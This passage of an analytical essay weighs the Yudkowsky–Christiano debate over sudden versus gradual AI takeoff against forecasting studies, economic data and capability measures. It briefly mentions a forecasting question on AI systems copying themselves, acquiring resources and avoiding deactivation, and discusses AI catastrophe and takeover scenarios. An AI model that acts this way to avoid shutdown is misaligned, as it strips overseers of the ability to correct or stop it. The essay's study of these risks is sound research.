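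Christiano preferred this second reading. In 2010 he had put the chance of transformative AI by 2023 at about 5 percent, and in 2018 at about 2 percent. He wasn't sure that Yudkowsky had expected it sooner. Christiano thought they disagreed about how much weak AI would matter, and that each increase in its impact was evidence on that question. The commenter was fairly sure that Yudkowsky did expect general AI sooner. Other people can't tell which of these calculations to use unless a forecaster gives ranges for both dates and revenue.

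### Asking both sides for their numbers

In all these calculations, one person supplies the probabilities for somebody else's view. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried asking both sides instead. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project from April and May 2023 that brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Eleven were skeptics, including nine "superforecasters" with outstanding forecasting records. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, had recommended most of them.

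Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued online and in video calls, and helped generate about 250 ideas for questions whose answers might change someone's mind. The researchers turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, almost all with answers due by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

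The researchers scored each question by how much a person should expect to learn from the answer. Let *q* be the person's present probability of catastrophe and *c* the probability of the event in the question. If the event happens, *q* changes to *p*₁, and if it doesn't, to *p*₀. The value of the question is

*c* · *D*(*p*₁, *q*) + (1 − *c*) · *D*(*p*₀, *q*), where *D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

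*D* is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Dividing a question's value by that of a perfect question, one that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen, gives a percentage. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and the chance of the event at 35 percent. If the event would raise the risk to 28 percent and its absence would lower it to 15.7 percent, asking whether the event will happen is worth about 2 percent as much as a perfect question.

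People could score questions about takeoff in the same way. On the three-year revenue question, with its probabilities of 80 and 40 percent, someone undecided between the two forecasts would lower their belief in a sharp break to 33 percent if revenue passed the level and raise it to 75 percent if it didn't. That question would score about 12 percent of what a perfect question would. In the study, the median score for a participant's best question was about 5 percent in the concerned group and 10 percent among the skeptics.

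A second score measures whether an answer would bring two people closer together, by comparing their disagreement now with their expected disagreement after they learn the answer. If their probabilities are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is (*a* − *b*) multiplied by the difference between the logarithms of their odds. The expected value weights the possible answers using the geometric mean of the odds that the two people give to the event.

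### What the study found

The two groups hardly converged. The median skeptic went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant went from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the public and political response to AI rather than to the skeptics' arguments. Other such projects report more movement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, found that about 34 percent reported a change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

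The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. For one typical pair, a skeptic at 0.2 percent and a concerned participant at 22.9 percent, a "yes" would widen the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the skeptic hardly at all. A "no" would narrow it to about 19. Both thought "no" more likely, so, as with Alice and Bob, most of the expected movement comes from that answer. On average, the question should reduce their disagreement by about 5 percent, or roughly one percentage point.

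The question of whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4 percent a year from 2023 to 2030 scored zero. The median member of each group would not have changed their estimate of the risk, whatever the answer. Some pointed out that growth had been that high in the late 1990s, and many saw no clear connection with catastrophe. Participants spent at most ten minutes on this question, so the result may partly reflect a lack of thought. The result also concerns the risk of catastrophe, and growth could still be informative about how abrupt a takeoff will be.

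The two groups disagreed more about faster growth. The researchers asked whether world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15 percent in some year by 2070. The median probability was 43 percent in the concerned group and 2 percent among the skeptics, and every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of a catastrophe. Ten thought it would make one more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it made no difference.

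Two concerned participants, under the aliases Vincent and Stella, would change their estimates in opposite directions after the same economic boom. Vincent would put the risk at 60 percent with the boom and 14 percent without it, because he thinks AI that can transform the economy is probably powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella would put it at 1 percent with the boom and about 20 percent without it. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so she reasoned that a boom on this scale would show that people had learned to control very powerful AI. If the boom happened, Vincent and Stella would disagree much more than before. For an economic test of takeoff to work, people have to agree beforehand on which side each result favors.

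Among the questions due by 2030, each group would learn most from whether people like themselves had changed their minds. One question asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25 to 6 percent, while seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change theirs.

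Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic expected this by 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar chances of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years: 40 percent for the concerned participants and 30 percent for the skeptics.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives a reason why no question did better. If people disagree a lot, probably no single question would greatly reduce their disagreement on average, because otherwise they would already disagree less. That seems mostly right when people agree about how likely each answer is, but when they don't, each side can expect the other to be surprised. By the skeptics' own probabilities, the METR question was worth very little to them.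 Rosenberg and colleagues found that it was worth about 120 times as much using the concerned group's probabilities of a "yes", and a gap that large is a good reason to bet.

The sample was small, and when the researchers tested how much the rankings depended on chance, only a few of the top questions reliably kept their places. The team has since published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Most of the questions will not have answers until 2030.

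The institute recruited the skeptics from an earlier tournament it ran, which has already produced some results. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to AI benchmark results that had since occurred. They had badly underestimated the speed of AI progress. But in the 2023 project, questions about AI's abilities in coding and mathematics had no value to the median skeptic as evidence about catastrophe, so a skeptic could admit the mistake and still see no reason to worry more.

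## Economic indicators: output, AI revenue, investment and asset prices

At the end of October 2026, a single AI company had revenue of about $81 billion a year at its current rate, while the world economy was on course to grow by about 3 percent, as it does in most years. People who lean toward Christiano can cite the company's revenue, and people who lean toward Yudkowsky can cite the growth rate. Readers can judge these figures as evidence only if they know what each man said beforehand and how long before a takeoff each indicator should move.

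### World output and productivity

Yudkowsky agreed in 2021 that a year of 10 percent growth, clearly caused by AI, would sound like Christiano's forecast coming true, but no such year has occurred. In October 2026 the IMF raised its forecast of world growth for the year by a tenth of a point from July, to 3.1 percent, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) called that "still sluggish". World growth in recent years was highest in 2021, at more than 6 percent, but that was a rebound from a fall of about 3 percent in the first year of the pandemic, and Yudkowsky had asked to exclude such rebounds.

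War has reduced growth while AI has raised it. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes that oil will average $95.74 a barrel in 2026, largely because of the conflict in the Middle East. So growth of 3.1 percent doesn't mean that AI contributed nothing. But AI could have added the missing seven points only if the war had reduced world growth by the same amount, and nobody thinks it did.

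So far, AI has contributed to output mostly through purchases of equipment. According to *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (Hou 后, 2026), a Chinese news report on the IMF's forecast, the IMF treats the AI boom as a boost to demand and thinks it remains to be seen whether AI will also make the economy more productive. Both AI forecasts are about what AI can produce, but a data center adds to output in the year a company builds it, even if its computers never do anything useful.

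American productivity figures come closer to measuring what AI produces. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming was 2.4 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. It has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the current business cycle began at the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous cycle and close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947. That was three years before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't explain all of the faster growth.

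In the latest quarter, productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics had first estimated 3.6 percent for the quarter, and its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* had estimated 2.1 percent for the full year. One good quarter is weak evidence when routine corrections are this large. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7 percent in the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. AI may have contributed, but the share has been drifting down since about 2000, and neither man made a prediction about it.

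This evidence doesn't favor either forecast by much (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). AI sales are still only about a thousandth of world output, so both sides would have expected ordinary growth at this stage.

Growth of 10 percent would also give less warning than it seems to. In the simple additive model, if AI output triples every year, growth reaches 10 percent three years before the first one-year doubling. If AI output grows tenfold a year, growth reaches 10 percent only in the last year before the doubling, too late for published statistics to help. If Yudkowsky is right, growth never reaches 10 percent.

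The other argument people draw from output is based on historical precedent. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied a version of the doubling test to past world output, looking for any doubling that did not follow an earlier one taking at most four times as long. It found none since 3000 BC, including during the Industrial Revolution. It used output estimates listed on Wikipedia, most of which come from the economist J. Bradford DeLong.

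One case nearly fails. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. The case passes only because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, so the fast growth that followed was partly a recovery, again like a rebound from a pandemic.

Both apparent failures came before 3000 BC, and the data for the earlier one are so thin that AI Impacts had to extrapolate. Output doubled in the 6,000 years up to 4000 BC. In the 15,000 years before that, it grew by a third of the amount needed for a doubling, which suggests that a full doubling would have taken about 45,000 years, far more than the 24,000 the test allows.

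Sharp breaks look rare in this record, but the earlier one coincides with the beginning of agriculture, the only technology in the record before 3000 BC that changed how nearly everyone lived. The quiet five thousand years since then should therefore give little reassurance to someone who thinks AI is a change on that scale, and more to someone who thinks it resembles steam power. What we can infer from the precedents depends mostly on what kind of technology AI is.

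### AI revenue

Christiano expected AI revenue to reach the trillions before the end, which Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. Much smaller sums were compatible with both views. In their published chat log, Christiano said that AI revenue could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year just by taking over money companies already spend on technology research. Yudkowsky could imagine AI companions alone becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry within ten years.

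Revenue has now reached that range. Anthropic told the US securities regulator that its run rate was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate projects recent sales over a year, so it exceeds what a fast-growing company has actually earned. Anthropic's third-quarter sales were $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). OpenAI had already reported more than $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, so the two companies together have very probably passed $100 billion.

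On Christiano's logarithmic scale, reaching $100 billion without a break favors the gradual forecast by 3 to 1, or by 2.3 to 1 if the range extends to $100 trillion.

Yudkowsky would have grounds to dispute both numbers. He had said in advance that a hundred-billion-dollar AI industry would not surprise him, whereas the calculation assumes that a sharp-break forecaster gave this much revenue only one chance in three. But he described it as something people might see if the world lasted another ten years, which he was not at all sure it would, and revenue reached that level in about five. A ratio of 2 seems a reasonable compromise. The ratio will be more informative at $1 trillion, where revenue would start to be surprising on Yudkowsky's view.

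Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1,127 percent higher than a year earlier, a little over a twelvefold increase, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026). In the additive model, Christiano loses the doubling test if AI output as a whole keeps growing by more than about 3.2 times a year. So the revenue that supports his general view, that AI becomes economically important before the end, may also be a sign that he will lose the test he proposed. In his comments on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he gave this as his reason for raising his odds of losing.

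Anthropic is only one company, and some of its growth may have come at its competitors' expense. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that the company has also warned investors that its growth may slow sharply. If revenue tripled annually from $81 billion, it would reach $1 trillion in about 2.3 years and $10 trillion in 4.4. If it grew twelvefold annually, it would reach $1 trillion in one year and $10 trillion in about two. The revenue test could therefore give several years of warning or hardly any, depending on a growth rate that nobody can forecast with confidence.

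Christiano once guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, would climb quickly to something under $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he might be talked into betting on "literally anything else but that". Starting from $10 million in 2021, Christiano's forecast gives $160 million in 2025. Anthropic reported that its coding assistant, Claude Code, passed a revenue run rate of $1 billion in November 2025, six months after its general release, so Yudkowsky would have won the bet.

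Yudkowsky's instinct was good, but it shows less about takeoff than it might seem to. He had also said that he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, so he was betting against a narrow forecast rather than offering his own. Still, Christiano had told him that big jumps in value would surprise him, and coding assistants grew much faster than Christiano had in mind. If many AI products grow this way, they will count against Christiano's expectation of steady annual doublings, even while their total revenue supports it.

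### Investment made in hope of revenue

When Christiano talked about trillions of dollars going into AI research, Yudkowsky asked whether investors would be paying in hope of future profit or because profits were already in the trillions. Christiano answered that it would be largely hope, but that revenues would probably be in the trillions as well. Yudkowsky's "pretty darn prohibited" was a response to both the investment and the revenue. A little over an hour later, he allowed that a trillion dollars might go into what looks like AI research before some odd prototype ended the world. High revenue would therefore be much stronger evidence against his forecast than high investment.

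AI investment far exceeds AI revenue. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were planning capital spending of roughly $650 billion for the year, most of it on data centers, after about $400 billion in 2025. Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of it by the end of 2030, EconoTimes reports. That is more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds the company's current annual sales. Companies are borrowing much of the money. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

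These sums overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. When Anthropic rents computers from a cloud company, its spending is the cloud company's revenue, and the cloud company justifies building the data center by the revenue it expects. Amazon and Alphabet also own stakes in Anthropic. The Bank of England called such financing circular. Payments between AI companies are poor evidence that AI is useful to anyone else, so payments from customers outside the industry deserve more weight.

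The boom fits several of Christiano's 2021 predictions. He expected chip manufacturing to grow enormously and buyers to bid up the prices of its inputs. According to Hou, the IMF observed in October 2026 that goods prices in some rich countries had begun to reflect the rapidly rising cost of memory chips. It also expected the economy of South Korea, which makes many of those chips, to grow by 3.3 percent in 2026 despite the war. Christiano did not expect steel production to rise, because he thought companies would put their new capacity into computers. The lack of a general industrial boom therefore isn't evidence against him.

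The pace of investment also fits his view. He had said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion over AI's entire history to $1 trillion in one year. Capital spending is not the same as research spending, but the increase from $400 billion to $650 billion, though steep, is much smaller than the jump he described.

Yudkowsky thought that AI investment would grow rapidly mainly if AI found a way to make huge profits that bureaucrats could not block. That condition was too restrictive, because investors committed hundreds of billions of dollars before anyone was making profits of that kind. According to Dina, Anthropic told investors in October that it had made a profit in the third quarter on an adjusted basis, which usually leaves out costs such as shares given to employees. 24/7 Wall St. lists an operating loss of $567 million for the same quarter.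 By either measure, the company was close to breaking even.

When Christiano predicted huge speculative rises in the value of AI companies, Yudkowsky asked whether they would exceed those of Tesla or Bitcoin, which had both soared without much effect on housing or steel. AI has since gone well past both. In October 2025 the chip designer Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion, about three times the combined value of Tesla and all bitcoins on the night of the conversation. But Yudkowsky's underlying point, that enormous investment can coexist with an ordinary economy, has held so far.

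Investment could plausibly give warning several years before AI transforms the economy, because companies order chips a year or two before they can sell what the chips produce. But it also gives false alarms. Railway investors in the 1840s and telephone companies in the 1990s spent vast sums in the hope of revenue, and many lost the money.

### Adoption

Yudkowsky also gave a rough forecast of adoption, saying that if the world lasted until 2035, he could perhaps see neural networks becoming as common as computers were in 1995 or 2005. He doubted this would satisfy Christiano, who predicted "much wider adoption". Christiano added, however, that a few very large companies could account for much of AI's impact without everyone using it.

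By some measures AI is already near Yudkowsky's 2035 level. About half of American workers used a computer at work in the late 1990s. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* reports that 53 percent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026. But only 16 percent used it daily, and asking a chatbot a question every few months is not comparable to how an office worker used a spreadsheet in 1997.

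Businesses look slower to adopt AI and profit from it. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August) found that 37 percent of companies saw any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before.

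One AI company sells twelve times as much as it did a year ago, while the adoption rate has stayed at 37 percent, probably because most of the new revenue comes from customers who were already using AI and now use far more of it. A programmer who hands a day's work to a team of AI agents pays for much more computing than one who asks for a few lines of code, but neither changes the number of businesses that use AI. Because adoption surveys count users rather than how much they use AI, they probably miss most of the growth in use.

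The pattern loosely fits Yudkowsky's claim that regulation and habit keep useful technology out of most of the economy. Computing and publishing are lightly regulated and have adopted AI fastest, as he would predict. But their work also consists of text and code, which is what AI does best, so Christiano would predict the same. The pattern is therefore about equally likely under both takeoff forecasts, a likelihood ratio of about 1. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect no takeoff, predicted slow adoption more explicitly than either.

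### Interest rates

Asset prices depend on what investors expect, so they might reveal a takeoff before output does. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish presented the best-known version of this idea in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). The EMH, or efficient-market hypothesis, holds that prices already reflect what investors know. They argued that people would save less if they expected AI to make everyone rich, because they would have plenty of money later, or to kill everyone, because they would have no use for their savings. If enough investors held either belief, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

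The standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, is

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *h*.

Here *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is the growth they expect in their consumption, and *γ* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. The last term, *h*, is the chance each year that everyone dies. If impatience is 1 percent, *γ* is 1, and people expect 2 percent growth and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3 percent. If they expected 30 percent growth instead, it would be 31 percent. If they expected 2 percent growth and a 10 percent chance of extinction each year, it would be 13 percent.

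Long-term rates were far below such levels, so Chow and his colleagues concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI of either kind within about thirty years. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, uses surveys from many countries to support the argument's premise that real rates rise when people expect faster growth.

The argument is much better at ruling out confident expectations of explosive growth than modest ones. Suppose investors in a thirty-year bond see some chance of ten ordinary years followed by twenty years of 30 percent growth. If that growth happens, everyone will be so rich when the bond pays out that the payment will hardly matter to them, so the bond's value today comes almost entirely from the chance that growth stays ordinary. A 10 percent chance of explosive growth therefore lowers the bond's price by about 10 percent,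 which, spread over thirty years, raises the yield only from 3 percent to about 3.35 percent. A 50 percent chance raises it to 5.3 percent.

Extinction within the thirty years has almost exactly the same effect at the same probabilities, because a payment to dead people is also worth nothing. So a high yield would not show whether investors were hopeful or frightened. It would show even less about whether they expected a sharp break or a gradual takeoff, since either would make a distant payment nearly worthless. Interest rates could help test whether investors expect any takeoff soon, but Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how abrupt it would be.

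Real yields have risen since the argument appeared. The yield on thirty-year inflation-protected US bonds rose from about 1.5 percent in January 2023 to about 2.5 percent at the end of 2025. If AI were the only cause, the increase would mean that investors saw a 26 percent higher chance of one of the extreme outcomes within thirty years. But other causes are possible. According to Hou, the IMF's discussion of the rising cost of long-term government borrowing focuses on public debt, refinancing and persistent inflation. Companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centers also push rates up, and would do so even if they expected only a decent profit from AI.

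In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI news by looking at US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the usual economic model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely, perhaps because the releases disappointed people who had expected more. The result is suggestive at most, because the number of releases was limited and other news moves bond yields every day. But it does not support the idea that investors were growing more convinced of a takeoff with each release.

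### Share prices

Shares in AI companies fell in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent on November 5, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

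Those worries are about who will make money and when, not about whether AI will change the world abruptly. The IMF had warned in October that investors might reassess how profitable AI would be, which could cut investment and set off a fall in share prices. The falls will matter for the forecasts if they lead companies to build less, because Christiano's forecast depends on heavy investment continuing, but by early December it was too soon to tell whether they would.

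Even a much larger movement in share prices would be hard to interpret. A share is worth its expected future profits, discounted at interest rates. If investors expected a gradual takeoff, they would expect higher profits from AI companies but also higher interest rates, which make distant profits worth less today. If they expected a catastrophe, they would expect those profits never to arrive. A crash could therefore mean either that investors had lost faith in AI or that they expected it to become dangerously powerful.

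Christiano made a testable prediction about share prices, and it was wrong. He expected Nvidia to fall relative to other companies exposed to AI, because competitors would erode the very high markup on its chips, and he accepted the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as a comparison. He had already lost a similar bet over the previous year, when his other semiconductor shares rose 50 percent and Nvidia rose 70 percent. The two men never set a time period, but by the end of 2025 Nvidia's shares had risen about eightfold since their conversation, and TSMC's about two and a half times.

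Nvidia's lead is weak evidence about takeoff. Paul Christiano thinks crowded fields leave few large advantages for one company to hold, and Yudkowsky had said that Nvidia's lead sounded "pretty un-Paul-ish". Nvidia kept its lead through the largest investment boom in the industry's history. This is only one company, but Christiano chose the example, and it is the kind Yudkowsky had in mind.

The deeper problem with asset prices is that they reflect only what investors believe, and under the sharp-break forecast most people will not see the end coming. Yudkowsky would therefore predict low interest rates and high share prices right up to the end, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't expect such an end, would predict them too. Prices are evidence about the world only to the extent that investors know something about it, and it isn't clear that investors know more about this subject than the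 forecasters do. Some people at the AI laboratories surely do know more, but they are too few to easily move the price of thirty-year government bonds.

An investor who expects extinction also has little to gain by being right because, unlike a bet on a bankruptcy, a bet on extinction can't be collected. About all the investor can do is borrow money and spend it beforehand, so even well-founded fear would affect asset prices only weakly.

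Markets can react slowly even when investors have good reason to pay attention. American shares reached a record on February 19, 2020, almost a month after China locked down Wuhan, then fell by a third in less than five weeks. Investors recognized the pandemic before it showed up in output figures, but prices gave only weeks of warning.

### Two readings of the record

People who follow this dispute closely have changed their views in opposite directions on roughly the same facts. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2025 to an essay in which Byrnes defended the possibility of a very sudden takeoff. Greenblatt did not think that experience had already refuted such scenarios, and he gave about a 3 percent chance to an extreme one, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks.

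He did think the evidence had shifted. The view he was criticizing implied almost nothing about the economic effects of earlier AI or about investment in it, though Yudkowsky at least had expected no early effects. A more gradual view implied massive investment, which had since happened. He put the likelihood ratio at about 2 to 1 in favor of the gradual view. He added, correctly, that this wouldn't make much difference to anyone who had been very confident, since a person at 90 percent would fall only to about 82 percent.

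In 2026 Max H, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argued that events had favored Yudkowsky. He began with a joke among people who bet on prediction markets, that nothing ever happens. He argued that someone in 2021 who saw a demonstration of today's coding agents, and heard that any business could buy them at a tolerable price, would have expected the world to look much stranger than it does. Markets were booming, but the wider effects on the economy and society seemed small for AI this capable. He now thought it more likely that things would go on feeling normal for most people "until they very suddenly don't".

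One commenter pointed out that AI companies' revenue was already about 0.4 percent of American output and had been tripling every year. The commenter thought that Yudkowsky's model implied significantly lower revenue, and that Christiano, given good information about what AI could do, would have guessed somewhat too high but not absurdly so. Max H answered that he had meant small relative to what AI can do, not in absolute terms. He also thought that people in 2021, told how capable AI would be by now, would have expected to know already whether a four-year doubling would come first, which was still an open question.

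The same critic conceded to Max H. that Christiano had apparently expected more than $10 trillion of revenue before AI could easily take over the world, and that this now looked unlikely. But the critic said that more than $1 trillion looked likely, which on a logarithmic scale would be closer to Christiano's view than to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky never gave a number, so that comparison depends on what figure his forecast implies. If his forecast means a peak of about $100 billion and Christiano's means about $30 trillion, a peak of $1 trillion is closer to Yudkowsky's forecast, while one of $3 trillion is closer to Christiano's.

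Greenblatt and Max H are mostly answering different questions. Investment on this scale is evidence that AI's effects build up gradually, while low revenue from very capable AI is evidence that they don't. Both observations can be correct, in which case they partly cancel out.

Max H's reading is the more likely of the two to weaken with time, because AI may look underused only while its abilities are new. Anthropic's revenue has since been growing about twelvefold a year, as we would expect if the economy were catching up with the technology. If revenue stalls over the next two or three years while AI keeps improving, his reading will become much stronger. So far, the economic record as a whole seems to favor the gradual forecast by about 2 to 1, counting revenue and investment as a single boom.

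| Indicator | Christiano beforehand | Yudkowsky beforehand | Likely warning | Latest figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 10% growth in a year, very likely | Stays on trend | Three years to none | 3.1% for 2026 | About 1 |
| US productivity | No figure | No figure | Similar to output | Up 2.4% in a year | About 1 |
| AI revenue | Trillions | Trillions nearly ruled out | One to several years | $81 billion run rate at Anthropic | 2 to 3 for gradual |
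| AI investment | Trillions, largely in hope of profit | Rapid growth needs huge profits, but a trillion is possible | Several years, with false alarms | About $650 billion planned by four companies for 2026 | About 2 for gradual, same boom as revenue |
| Adoption | Much wider than Yudkowsky expects | Like computers in 1995 or 2005, by 2035 | Years | A quarter of US businesses | About 1 |
| Real interest rates | No figure | No figure | Unknown | About 2.5% on 30-year US bonds, end of 2025 | About 1 |
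| AI share prices | Large speculative rises, Nvidia lagging | Could soar without changing the economy | Perhaps weeks | Chip shares down a quarter in two months | About 1 |

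## Technical indicators: jumps in ability, leads between laboratories and AI doing AI research

AI sales are still too small a part of the world economy for output figures to favor either forecast. But in 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano also made conflicting predictions about how AI itself would develop, and people can check some of them without waiting for the economy to respond.

### Coding assistants

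OpenAI had just demonstrated its coding assistant Codex when Yudkowsky and Christiano talked. Yudkowsky thought it had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level, since the next-best assistant on sale was not useful. Christiano answered that Codex was not useful yet either. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up coding very significantly before the end. He thought a technology arrives suddenly only if nobody builds a first version until it is good enough to be a very big deal, and that people usually build one somewhat earlier. Yudkowsky expected various jumps and some imitators, but he did not rule out five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years.

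Events were closer to Christiano's description. For the first few years, most programmers used AI to complete a line or a function. In 2025 many began handing whole tasks to agents, which edit files, run tests and fix their own mistakes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) felt that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, were an inflection point. In his view they were only incrementally better than their predecessors, but in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", so that they could suddenly solve many much harder coding problems.

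Anthropic reported that by June 2026, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that people who used its Claude Code spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that people still made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

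Claude was writing 80 percent of Anthropic's code by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, or over 90 percent, according to The Decoder. These shares exaggerate the gain in productivity, because a program can be longer without being better. TokenFeed reports that Anthropic's figures showed an eightfold rise in productivity, but the company thought this was almost certainly too high. In a survey, 130 employees put the gain at fourfold, and Anthropic suspected that even this was somewhat high.

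AI has gone from being nearly useless for coding to speeding it up a great deal, without a catastrophe, as Christiano predicted. Yudkowsky predicted so little that this hardly contradicts him, though it counts slightly against his idea of a threshold of generality. Christiano asked him whether he would be surprised if AI was a pretty big deal in ten years but there was still no "crazy AGI", and Yudkowsky answered, "Mildly but not too surprising". Mild surprise might correspond to a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of the gradual forecast.

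### Whether abilities jumped

Christiano wanted to compare the rate of AI progress before and after any supposed jump. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could and asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested the computing power needed to do a fixed task, or the quality of results for a fixed amount of spending. Yudkowsky thought the computing measure would be cool to have but not obviously relevant to anything important.

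Researchers have since built two widely used measures. One comes from METR, the testing organization, which has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then estimates the task length at which each AI system succeeds half the time, called the system's time horizon. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus had a time horizon of about four minutes. The horizon of the best systems used to double every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year) and has more recently doubled about every four months (eightfold growth a year). At the faster rate, the horizon grows from four minutes to twelve hours in two and a half years.

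The other measure is an index from Epoch AI, a research institute, that combines dozens of benchmarks. Epoch assumes that a model with ability *C* will score about 1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))) on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting this formula to all the scores puts every model on one scale, even models tested on different benchmarks. In December 2025 Epoch found that the best score on the index had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 points a year before that.

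Progress accelerated on both measures, but it did not jump. If progress doubles in speed for a year, AI ends that year one year ahead of its old trend. Christiano eventually estimated that DeepMind's strongest Go program was ten years ahead of trend, and no general AI system since has come close to that on either measure. He also expected progress to accelerate, so the acceleration is consistent with his forecast.

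A steady rise in a measure can still feel like a jump to a user. Suppose an AI's time horizon *h* grows eightfold a year, and its chance of completing a task of length *t* is *h*/(*h* + *t*). One customer needs it to complete single eight-hour tasks, while another needs it to complete ten of them in a row.

| Time | Time horizon | Completes one eight-hour task | Completes ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
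| Start | 1 hour | 11% | Practically never |
| After one year | 8 hours | 50% | 0.1% |
| After two years | 64 hours | 89% | 31% |
| After three years | 512 hours | 98% | 86% |

The first customer sees steady improvement, while the second sees a product that is worthless for a year and mostly works two years later. In practice, people check an agent's work between tasks, so its usefulness rises less abruptly than in the last column. Yudkowsky similarly thought GPT-3 had few uses because it was "not quite right and not quite complete", like a self-driving car that handles 99 percent of situations. Christiano thought GPT-3's real problem was that it was "still really dumb".

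The answer also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a time horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a much shorter one on other work. An average across tasks could therefore rise steadily while one ability jumps. Apart from his bet on the Mathematical Olympiad, Yudkowsky never said which ability he expected to jump.

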